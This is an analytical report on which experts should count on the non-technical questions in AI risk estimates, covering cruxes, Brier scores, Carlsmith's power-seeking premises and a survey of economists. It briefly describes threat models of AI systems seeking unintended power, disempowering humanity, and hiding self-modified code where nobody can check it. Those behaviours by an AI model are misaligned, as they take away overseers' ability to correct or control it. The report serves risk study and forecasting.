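# Whose expertise should count on the non-technical questions in AI risk

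## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An estimate of AI risk is a probability that, by some date, artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. Researchers informally call this probability p(doom). In September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), discussion of figures of 10%, 20% and higher spread from insiders to lawmakers, investors and the general public. Part of any such figure depends on machine learning questions about what AI systems will be able to do and whether their makers can control them. The rest depends on how economies, governments and firms behave, which other disciplines study.

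Two hypothetical people, Mara and Jonas, agree about the technology. Both think there is a 50% chance that by 2035 there will be AI systems that could cause a catastrophe if nobody restrained them. Both think that if such systems exist and governments fail to act in time, the chance of catastrophe is 40%. For simplicity, both also assume that timely action prevents it altogether. Mara is 95% confident that governments would act in time, while Jonas is only 50% confident. Mara's estimate of the risk is therefore 1% and Jonas's is 10%, and this tenfold difference comes entirely from their disagreement about politics.

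An AI researcher's opinion probably deserves extra weight on one part of that question. What counts as "in time" depends on how much warning the technology gives, and someone who trains these systems may know whether dangerous abilities tend to appear gradually or suddenly. But training neural networks doesn't teach anyone how long a legislature takes to act on a warning. The answer matters because, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes, AI executives and researchers increasingly believe that they cannot safely slow the race by themselves and are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint.

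### Cruxes and conditional probability

The question that divides Mara and Jonas is a crux. *Crux*, a reference entry by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm on the forum LessWrong, defines a crux for one belief as another belief such that changing your mind about the second would also change your mind a lot about the first. *Double Crux*, by Duncan Sabien, describes a stricter version that the Center for Applied Rationality taught at its workshops, in which two people look for a second statement that they also disagree about and that would settle the original question for both of them. For example, two people who disagree about whether pupils should wear uniforms might also disagree about whether uniforms soften class distinctions. This is a double crux if both would agree that uniforms are a good idea if they soften class distinctions and not a good idea if they don't.

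Estimates of AI risk seldom hang on a single statement in this all-or-nothing way, so a looser sense is more useful. A crux, for this purpose, is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate of AI risk. Saying how much it would change takes conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. The usual notation is P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B". A person's overall estimate is the average of their conditional estimates, weighted by how likely they think each condition is. Assuming that dangerous systems exist:

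P(catastrophe) = P(governments act) × P(catastrophe | they act) + P(governments fail to act) × P(catastrophe | they fail)

For Mara this gives 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, and multiplying by the 50% chance that such systems exist gives 1%. For Jonas it gives 0.50 × 0 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, and multiplying by the same 50% gives 10%. A probability of catastrophe that assumes governments act is a conditional forecast.

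One real disagreement is close to Mara and Jonas's, though messier. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast very accurately in past tournaments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the groups nearly agreed on the technology. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Yet after eight weeks of reading, video calls and argument, the sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe by that date was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. The gap had four main sources: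 disagreements over how soon AI would far exceed humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. The last is political, so politics explains some of this gap, whereas it explains all of the gap between Mara and Jonas.

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how strong each crux was. For a typical worried participant, whose starting estimate was 25%, the most informative question was roughly equivalent to an event with a 20% chance of happening that would lower the estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average of the two possible estimates, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, equals the original 25. If a person's figures don't average out in this way, their forecasts contradict one another.

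A frightening event can be a weak crux if it is unlikely to happen. If AIs killed people in two incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first, the median sceptic's estimate of AI risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the same sceptic gave such incidents only a 0.2% chance, and so expected to learn very little from finding out whether they happened.

Knowing the answer to a crux is also different from knowing what the answer implies. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether global GDP would grow by more than 15% in any single year by 2070, which looks like a question for economists, and then how such growth would change the risk of catastrophe. Ten participants thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no net effect. Skill at forecasting GDP would not have settled this disagreement, because some took explosive growth as a sign that people had learned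 to control powerful AI and others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

A technical crux is about how AI systems work, for instance whether present training methods can produce systems far beyond human ability. A non-technical crux is about economies, institutions or societies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, sort the main disagreements into capability, takeoff (how quickly capabilities grow) and diffusion (how fast the technology spreads into use). Capability and takeoff are largely technical, though both also depend on money and chip supply, while diffusion is largely non-technical. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation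 of labour was 2116. Differences in how the questions were worded account for some of the 69-year gap. The rest presumably reflects the researchers' beliefs about employers, regulators and customers, subjects outside their field.

Other non-technical cruxes are about politics in the narrow sense. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks that a halt to AI development would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time, and that involving the public is not very dangerous. Many of the people Grace talks to disagree on both points.

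### The candidate judges

Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems. AI safety specialists study how those systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Economists know about growth, investment and the adoption of new technology, and sociologists know about how organisations notice or ignore danger. Political scientists know about states and regulation, and historians know about how earlier societies dealt with comparable shocks. Superforecasters qualify by the accuracy scores of their past forecasts and need not know any of these subjects in depth.

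AI systems are now candidates too. The economist Vivalt (2026) notes in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* that they already forecast geopolitical events better than people do. Vivalt also used language models to predict the measured effects of economic interventions from the researchers' plans, and the predictions were substantially better than simple benchmarks such as the average effect in other papers.

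The AI forecasting field relies on only a few of these groups. Sarma and colleagues want to add econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems, to expose assumptions that the current forecasters share. Some outsiders have joined the debate without being asked. During the public alarm of September 2026, the political scientist Bremmer (2026) addressed the doomsday rhetoric in *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*, and in Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026), policy scholars asked what regulation could do.

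In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Ferguson (2026) addresses the question that divides Mara and Jonas, arguing that once everyone starts talking about an issue, the probability of rational decision-making usually goes to zero. Participants in the 2023 study had drawn the opposite lesson from public attention. One halved their estimate of the risk, from 60% to 30%, partly because the shift in public awareness made a coordinated slowdown seem more likely. Both claims are about how societies react to alarm, and one could test them against past alarms. A historian may well know more of those cases than an AI researcher does, but that knowledge may not produce better forecasts.

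Experts also don't always keep to the questions of their own discipline. Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from a few percent over a decade to an explosion. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes this range largely to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence (systems that match people across most kinds of work) when most economists do not. An economist's low growth forecast may therefore depend on a technical assumption that has little to do with economics.

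### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, one collects every occasion on which a forecaster said 70% and counts how many of those events came true. Three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Forecasts made at 70% | Events that happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | Calibrated |
| B | 100 | 52 | Overconfident |
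| C | 100 | 88 | Underconfident |

The check needs many forecasts. With only ten, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 15% chance of seeing five or fewer of these events happen, and so of looking like B. Real forecasters do miss in B's direction. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Brier (1950) examined 85 forecasts of rain and found that when the stated chance was between 60% and 79%, it rained 40% of the time.

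But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated over the years, but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. That 30% is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Similarly, someone who forecasts the historical passage rate for every bill will be calibrated without distinguishing the bills that pass from those that fail.

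The Brier score, named after the meteorologist, takes account of both qualities. Score each event 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, take the difference between the forecast and that outcome, square it, and average over all the events:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means total confidence in the wrong answer every time. In an invented example, two forecasters predict three events, one of which happens. The first gives each event the base rate of one in three.

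| Event | Outcome | Base-rate forecast | Squared error | Second forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legislature passes an AI law | 1 | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| A firm withdraws an unsafe product | 0 | 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Two states sign a treaty | 0 | 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.22** | | **0.05** |

The second forecaster does better by telling the cases apart. Boldness has a price, however: with 90% on the treaty in place of 10%, the same forecaster would have scored 0.31, worse than the base rate. Brier's own example has the same shape. It rained on three occasions out of ten, the actual forecasts scored 0.095, and a constant 30% would have scored 0.21. (Brier counted rain and no rain separately, which doubles both figures.)

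Exaggeration also worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%.

Forecasters' scores can be compared only on the same questions, since some questions are much easier than others. Even on the same question, scores are of little help for rare events. If no catastrophe happens, Mara's 1% earns a score of 0.0001 and Jonas's 10% earns 0.01. Both scores look excellent, and a single outcome is very little evidence of which of them judged better. If the catastrophe does happen, the scores will come too late to be useful. Evidence about accuracy has to come from other questions, but Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most research on this kind of forecasting covers geopolitical events no more than two years ahead.

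### Three meanings of "expert"

People use the word "expert" for someone who knows a subject, someone who forecasts it accurately, or someone with a stake in the outcome or a right to be heard. In this report, a domain expert is someone with research or professional knowledge of the subject a question is about, whether or not they forecast it accurately. *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, reports that specialists forecasting in their own area did no better than specialists forecasting outside it, and that expertise raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

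Likewise, a person can be good at forecasting without knowing the subject. One sceptic in the 2023 study, asked about the future price of computing power, admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise". A superforecaster in that position may still produce a sensible estimate by extrapolating trends and avoiding extremes, but will not know which facts a specialist would have checked.

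Employees of AI companies have both knowledge and a stake, which makes their testimony hard to weigh. *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that the insiders who warn of catastrophe sincerely believe it, but denies that their sincerity gives anyone else a reason to believe it. Karpf says that nearly all of the AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, the movement around forums such as LessWrong. If that is right, agreement among its members is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, though it does not show that they are wrong. Their record of past forecasts would be better evidence of their judgment than their sincerity or their friendships.

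People whose jobs or safety depend on a decision may claim a right to be heard on it, even if they forecast badly. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist who agree on the facts may still weigh security against innovation differently. Accuracy scores can't be used to rank their values. But Mara and Jonas disagree about a probability, and only knowledge of the subject and accuracy in forecasting it count when choosing whose probability to use.

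The first step is to split the risk estimate into separate questions, so that "would governments act in time?" is answered separately from "what will the systems be able to do?". The second is to assign each question to the field that studies it. The third is to check how well people from that field, and the generalists who compete with them, have forecast similar things. The fourth is to weight the individual judges by the results. The last is to combine the estimates of the groups that still disagree into one probability.

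## Splitting an AI risk estimate into technical and non-technical questions

Mara's estimate has three links: whether dangerous systems will exist, whether governments will act in time, and how likely catastrophe is if they don't. Published estimates often have more. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, meaning AI systems that try to gain money, influence or control that nobody intended them to have, the analyst Joseph Carlsmith split the danger into six premises. Each has a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true, so the probability of the whole chain is their product:

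P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

Superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment later gave probabilities for the same premises. They worked alone at first, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and finalized their probabilities in May 2023.

| Premise (by 2070) | Kind | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation | Technical | 65% | 80% |
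| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Non-technical | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | Technical | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | Mixed | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Mixed | 40% | 5% |
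| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | Non-technical (ethical) | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

Some of these labels are debatable. The incentives in premise 2 come from customers, armies and rival firms, but they also depend on whether systems that plan are more useful than systems that don't, which is partly a technical question. Premise 4 is mixed because a flawed system does damage only if someone releases it, which depends on how firms test their products and how much they fear being overtaken. Premise 5 depends on how well the systems can resist correction and on whether governments and companies learn from smaller disasters. Premise 6 is about what counts as a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely a matter of philosophy, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

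The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and Carlsmith's to 25%, a fiftyfold difference. Premise 5 alone contributes a factor of eight, more than premises 4 and 6 together. Their views on how soon powerful AI will arrive, or how hard it is to control its aims, therefore don't explain why Carlsmith's total is higher. Most of the gap comes from their estimates of what happens after flawed systems are in use, which depends as much on how institutions behave as on the technology.

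### How much a link matters

A simple test of a crux is to compare the risk estimate if the answer is yes with the estimate if it is no. Call these Y and N, and let p be the probability of a yes. Since the overall estimate is their weighted average, pY + (1 − p)N, learning that the answer is yes moves it by (1 − p)(Y − N), and learning that it is no moves it by p(Y − N) in the other direction. Weighting each movement by its probability gives the average movement to expect from learning the answer:

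Expected movement = 2 × p × (1 − p) × |Y − N|

Mara and Jonas would both put the risk at 20% if they knew governments would fail to act in time, and at zero if they knew governments would act in time. Mara thinks failure is only 5% likely, so learning the answer would change her estimate by 1.9 percentage points on average. Jonas thinks it is 50% likely, so his estimate would change by 10 points. Research on how governments respond to warnings is therefore worth about five times as much to Jonas as to Mara.

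In a chain like Carlsmith's, a definite no at any link reduces the estimate to zero, and a definite yes divides it by that link's probability. For Carlsmith, premises 3 and 5 matter equally, since each has a probability of 40% and a yes to either would raise the estimate from 5% to about 13%. For the superforecasters they matter very differently. Certainty that safe systems are much harder to build would raise the product of their figures only from 0.2% to 0.4%, whereas certainty about premise 5 would raise it to about 4%. A machine-learning researcher who won the whole argument about premise 3 would hardly have changed their minds about the risk. (This arithmetic holds the other links fixed, which is often unrealistic.)

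### How splitting goes wrong

A chain gives the probability of only one path. Carlsmith's chain leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon, and any gradual loss of control that never involves a trillion-dollar failure. Treating 5% as the whole risk from AI implicitly assumes that every other path has zero probability.

The choice of path also affects which outcome looks normal. Nate Soares, a researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk above 77%, objected that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If catastrophe requires six things to happen, each with a conditional probability of 80%, its probability is 26%. If survival requires six such things instead, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so the way the question is laid out can strongly affect the estimate. Soares also expected civilisation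 to respond badly even to clear warnings. This belief is non-technical, and a chain that represents his view fairly has to include it.

Links can also depend on each other in ways that forecasters overlook. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Competent ones have a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system and a 10% chance of failing to correct it afterwards. For incompetent ones, both chances are 90%. Each failure has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the true probability of both is 41%, because a release is evidence that the institutions are incompetent, which raises the chance of a failed correction to 82%. Different experts might study the two failures and each give a good answer, but multiplying their answers would still underestimate the risk unless the second expert had assumed that the first failure had happened.

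Something like this may have affected the superforecasters' figures. Their probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate for the chain was 1%. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, since the product of the group's medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products. Another part may come from forecasters who didn't fully assume the earlier premises when they answered the later ones. Carlsmith accepts that splitting can bias an estimate downwards, but replies that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things would have to be true. It is sensible to ask forecasters for both the separate probabilities and the overall one, then find out why the overall figure differs from the product.

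When a condition is vague, two people can give different answers because they interpreted the question differently. One superforecaster gave two probabilities for premise 1, one for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness". The group as a whole gave an 80% chance that the systems in premise 1 would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by the same date. The definitions of these systems and of artificial general intelligence do differ, but Carlsmith doubts that they differ enough to justify the gap. The condition "governments act in time" doesn't specify which governments, what action or what deadline, so a political scientist and an AI researcher would probably interpret it differently.

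### What 560 people expected AI to do to the economy

Splitting a question also shows where people disagree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects by asking for forecasts with and without an assumed level of AI progress. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

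Three scenarios described what AI could do by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that writes literature reviews at the level of a capable doctoral student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. Respondents were to judge what AI could do rather than how widely it would be used, and an ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person does today.

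Economists on average gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The groups were close: the combined probability of moderate or rapid progress was 61% among economists, 62% among AI experts, 55% among superforecasters and 59% among the public. Their median forecasts of annual growth in US GDP, averaged over the five years before each date, were:

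| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050, all things considered | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth was 2.4% in 2025, so the typical respondent expected large advances in AI and almost no change in growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the same survey, the economists' explanations were mostly about conditions outside AI labs. They pointed to the decades that earlier technologies took to affect productivity, and to ageing populations, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants.

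Economists expected larger changes in employment and the distribution of wealth. The share of adults working or looking for work was 62.6% in early 2025. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was 58.3% all things considered and 55.0% if AI progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid case, or around ten million jobs, to AI. With rapid progress, economists also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71.2% in 2023.

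The survey also covered institutional responsiveness. Economists estimated the probability that the United States would adopt each of six policies, such as retraining for displaced workers or a universal basic income, by the end of 2026. Their median estimates ranged from under 1% to 15%, with the highest for a large public programme to accelerate AI. Many respondents thought that rapid progress would eventually make new policies more likely, which is another reason not to treat the technical and political links as independent.

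### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

While the survey was under way, the economist Cunningham (2025) published *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, which collected fourteen forecasts of how much AI would add to annual growth. They ranged from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Cunningham concluded, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, the forecasters mostly agree about how an economy would absorb a given technology but disagree about how capable AI will become. If that were right, economists' knowledge would do little to settle the dispute.

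Karger and colleagues tested the claim by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean. By the law of total variance, if the forecasts fall into groups, the total variance equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages.

Imagine drawing one growth figure from all the economists' forecasts together. First draw a scenario S, then an economist F, then a growth rate G from the range that this economist thinks possible in that scenario. Grouping by scenario gives:

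Var(G) = E[Var(G | S)] + Var(E[G | S])

Here E means an average. The first term is the spread within scenarios, and grouping it by economist splits it again:

E[Var(G | S)] = E[Var(G | S, F)] + E[Var(E[G | S, F] | S)]

On the right, the first part is each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario, and the second is how much economists disagree with each other about that growth.

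The spread between scenarios, Var(E[G | S]), splits in the same way. Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so there are only two to consider. Let d be the difference in average growth between the rapid scenario and the merged one, and let p be an economist's probability of rapid progress. Then:

Var(E[G | S]) = d² × E[p(1 − p)] + d² × Var(p)

An economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance is unsure whether it will happen, and the first part measures that uncertainty. The second part is zero if all economists give the same probability and grows as their probabilities spread out.

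For economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was 1.49 percentage points, which makes the variance 2.23. It divides as follows:

| Source of the variance | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 1.76 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 0.36 |
| Individuals' uncertainty about which scenario will arrive | 4.9% | 0.11 |
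| Disagreement about which scenario will arrive | 0.3% | 0.01 |

The last two rows add up to 5.2% of the variance, and nearly all of that is each economist's own uncertainty about AI's capabilities rather than disagreement between economists. Disagreement between economists makes up only 16.4% of the variance, and about 98% of it is over what a given level of AI would do to the economy. This is the opposite of Cunningham's conclusion. The first row also matters to anyone choosing among judges, because even the best economist in the sample would be unsure, so identifying that economist would still leave most of the uncertainty.

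The last row is tiny partly because these economists thought the scenario made little difference to growth. The shares imply that d is only about one percentage point. If d were ten points and nothing else changed, both of the between-scenario amounts would be roughly a hundred times larger, and disagreement about which scenario will arrive would be about twice as large as disagreement about growth within a scenario. The study's appendix shows the same effect with two invented forecasters. Both expect rapid progress to raise growth by several points, but one gives it a 40% probability and the other 10%. The spread between scenarios makes up 89% of the variance.

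This partly reconciles the two results. Cunningham compared published models, several of which work out the consequences of extreme assumptions. The model with the 30-point figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect growth of that size over the next decade. The survey measured what people believe, and few of its economists expected effects that dramatic. The arrival date of very capable AI is a large crux among people who think it would transform growth, but it hardly matters among those who think it would add one point. How much capable AI would add to growth is itself largely a non-technical question.

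The boundary between AI and economics is also less clear than Cunningham's sentence suggests. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions. The first, which jobs AI can automate, is partly an economic question. The lowest forecast in Cunningham's collection, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. An AI researcher might challenge the 20% figure, but the 23% figure depends heavily on prices and how firms behave.

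### How far the result can be trusted

The survey's percentages don't carry over from GDP growth to p(doom), because a scenario with a 14% chance can contribute little to the variance of GDP and still contain nearly all of the danger. Suppose everyone agreed that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if AI progress is rapid and zero otherwise. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. An economist at 6.7% would then put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.7%, and one at 20% would put it at 2%. That threefold difference would come entirely from disagreement about AI progress. So people who disagree about economics when they forecast GDP can still disagree about technology when they estimate the risk of extinction.

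Each scenario also combines several abilities. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may differ on whether it includes excellent robots, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues concede that this would weaken their case against Cunningham, but they think the effect is small because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, towards faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

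Merging the slow and moderate scenarios creates a similar problem. Economists disagreed most about the slow scenario, where the middle half of their probabilities ranged from 16.8% to 60%, and the 16.1% includes that disagreement about capabilities. But the disagreement can't account for much of the 16.1%, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%. A gap that small would shift perhaps one or two points from the second row of the table to the fourth.

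Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, and 121 met the criteria for the final sample. The economists who answered were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and region, which changed the results little. Reweighting can't correct for traits nobody recorded, such as enough prior interest in AI to spend eight hours forecasting. They also had to exclude between 11% and 21% of the economists, depending on the question, because their answers implied an impossible distribution. This could happen when someone gave rapid progress a high probability but too narrow an overall range, so the exclusions may have removed some of the people for whom the scenario mattered most.

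The survey's interface prominently displayed historical data, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have anchored on it. A forecast of 10% growth seems odd next to seventy years of growth between roughly 2% and 4%, whatever scenario respondents are told to assume. Such anchoring would shrink d and therefore reduce the measured importance of disagreement about AI.

A separate panel of experts answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist on it gave rapid progress a 20% probability, double the figure in the main sample, but the median forecast of growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both. The panels contained different people, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it is some further evidence that economists' growth forecasts depend only weakly on their views about AI.

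The groups differ most clearly on growth by 2050 after rapid progress, which economists put at 3.5% and AI experts at 5.3%. An economy growing at the first rate doubles in about 20 years, and at the second in about 13. Both groups assumed the same scenario, so the gap could be a disagreement about economics, on which economists are the experts. It could also be technical, because the scenario fixes only what AI can do in 2030. AI experts may expect another twenty years of rapid improvement after that, while economists may expect a slowdown. For 2030, before any such difference could arise, the two medians are only 0.4 points apart. Asking both groups what AI will be able to do in 2040 would help to show how much of the later gap is technical.

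### Finding the disagreement in what people say

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, so it did not need experts to answer a survey. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, looked for premises that contradicted each other, and separated root contradictions from those that would disappear if another contradiction were settled. Two models did each task independently and a third merged their answers.

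On existential risk, 7,526 pairs of arguments had incompatible conclusions. In a typical pair, about 40% of the root contradictions were about causes, 26% about forecasts and 11% about values. Only 19% were about current facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 had also found little moral conflict. A typical case is the disagreement between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

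The method is inexpensive and needs no cooperation from the people it studies, but it counts every contradiction equally, whether the premise involved would change someone's estimate tenfold or barely move it. The sample is limited to one podcast's guests. Language models made most of the judgments, though two human coders checked the extracted arguments of thirty speakers.

Premises with the same label can also belong to different fields. LeCun argues that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for any one actor to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy argues that a system able to modify itself could store parts of its code where nobody can check them. Koçak and colleagues class both as causal claims, but an economist who studies innovation could better judge the first, and a computer scientist the second.

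## Deciding which field has the relevant knowledge

LeCun's and Yampolskiy's claims each belong to one field, but other questions belong to several. For example, would a company withdraw an AI system that earns much of its revenue if its own safety team reported serious evidence that the system was dangerous? The answer depends on the technology, the company's finances, how its managers treat bad news, and the law. An outsider has to choose whom to ask without being able to judge the subject directly, and usually without a forecasting record to consult.

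### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that can give a novice reason to trust one expert over another: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including degrees and accreditation), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices often can't judge experts' arguments, because the premises are technical. But they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other has no reply. If a political scientist says that the threat of lawsuits makes companies recall products, and an engineer objects that nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded, a novice can tell whether the political scientist has an answer. Goldman treats the ability to answer objections as a sign of expertise, though an unreliable one, since a skilled debater can look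 better informed than a real expert.

Agreement seems easier to use, since it only requires counting. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, that counting can mislead. Let H be the claim that the company would withdraw its system. On learning that expert X believes H, the novice should multiply the odds of H by:

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

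On learning that a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again by:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so Y's opinion changes nothing. Y's opinion also changes nothing if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, provided that Y is equally likely to agree whether X is right or wrong.

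Suppose the novice thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and X believes 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. Learning that X believes the claim should raise the novice's probability to 80%. Learning that Y, who is equally reliable and fully independent, also believes it should raise the probability to 94%. But if Y agrees with X 95% of the time when X is right and 80% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement should raise it only to 83%. If a thousand other people agree only because they copy X, the probability should stay at 80%.

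Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they belong to the same community or had the same training. Karpf's point about the close-knit AI safety community is one example, and economists who learned the same growth models from the same teachers are another. If a sociologist and an engineer reach the same conclusion by different routes, their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two engineers.

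Credentials show that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods, but not that those methods suit the question. To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An AI company's employees have a similar interest in saying that it would act responsibly, and a campaigner who raises money by warning about AI companies has the opposite interest. A bias that a whole discipline shares is harder to detect, because everyone an outsider might ask has it.

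Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. But few AI companies have faced the decision in question yet, so the records have to come from forecasts of other events.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that novices lack the expertise needed to apply Goldman's tests properly. To judge whether scientists depend on each other too much, for instance, a novice would have to know how much dependence their field needs. Levy's example of a dispute between fields is whether epidemiologists or economists should have had more say about lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. Evidence from past recessions didn't settle the dispute, because one estimate links the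 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, while other research finds that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. Levy concludes that people mostly use the tests to extend trust they already have, so the tests don't help those who trust the wrong sources.

*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that judges and jurors can often tell from credentials and track records when a witness is testifying outside their field. Both views may be right about different cases. A CV can show that a toxicologist has never studied bridges, but not which of two well-qualified toxicologists to believe. Choosing a field is usually more like the first problem, though the Covid dispute shows that it gets hard when two fields both have a good claim to the relevant knowledge.

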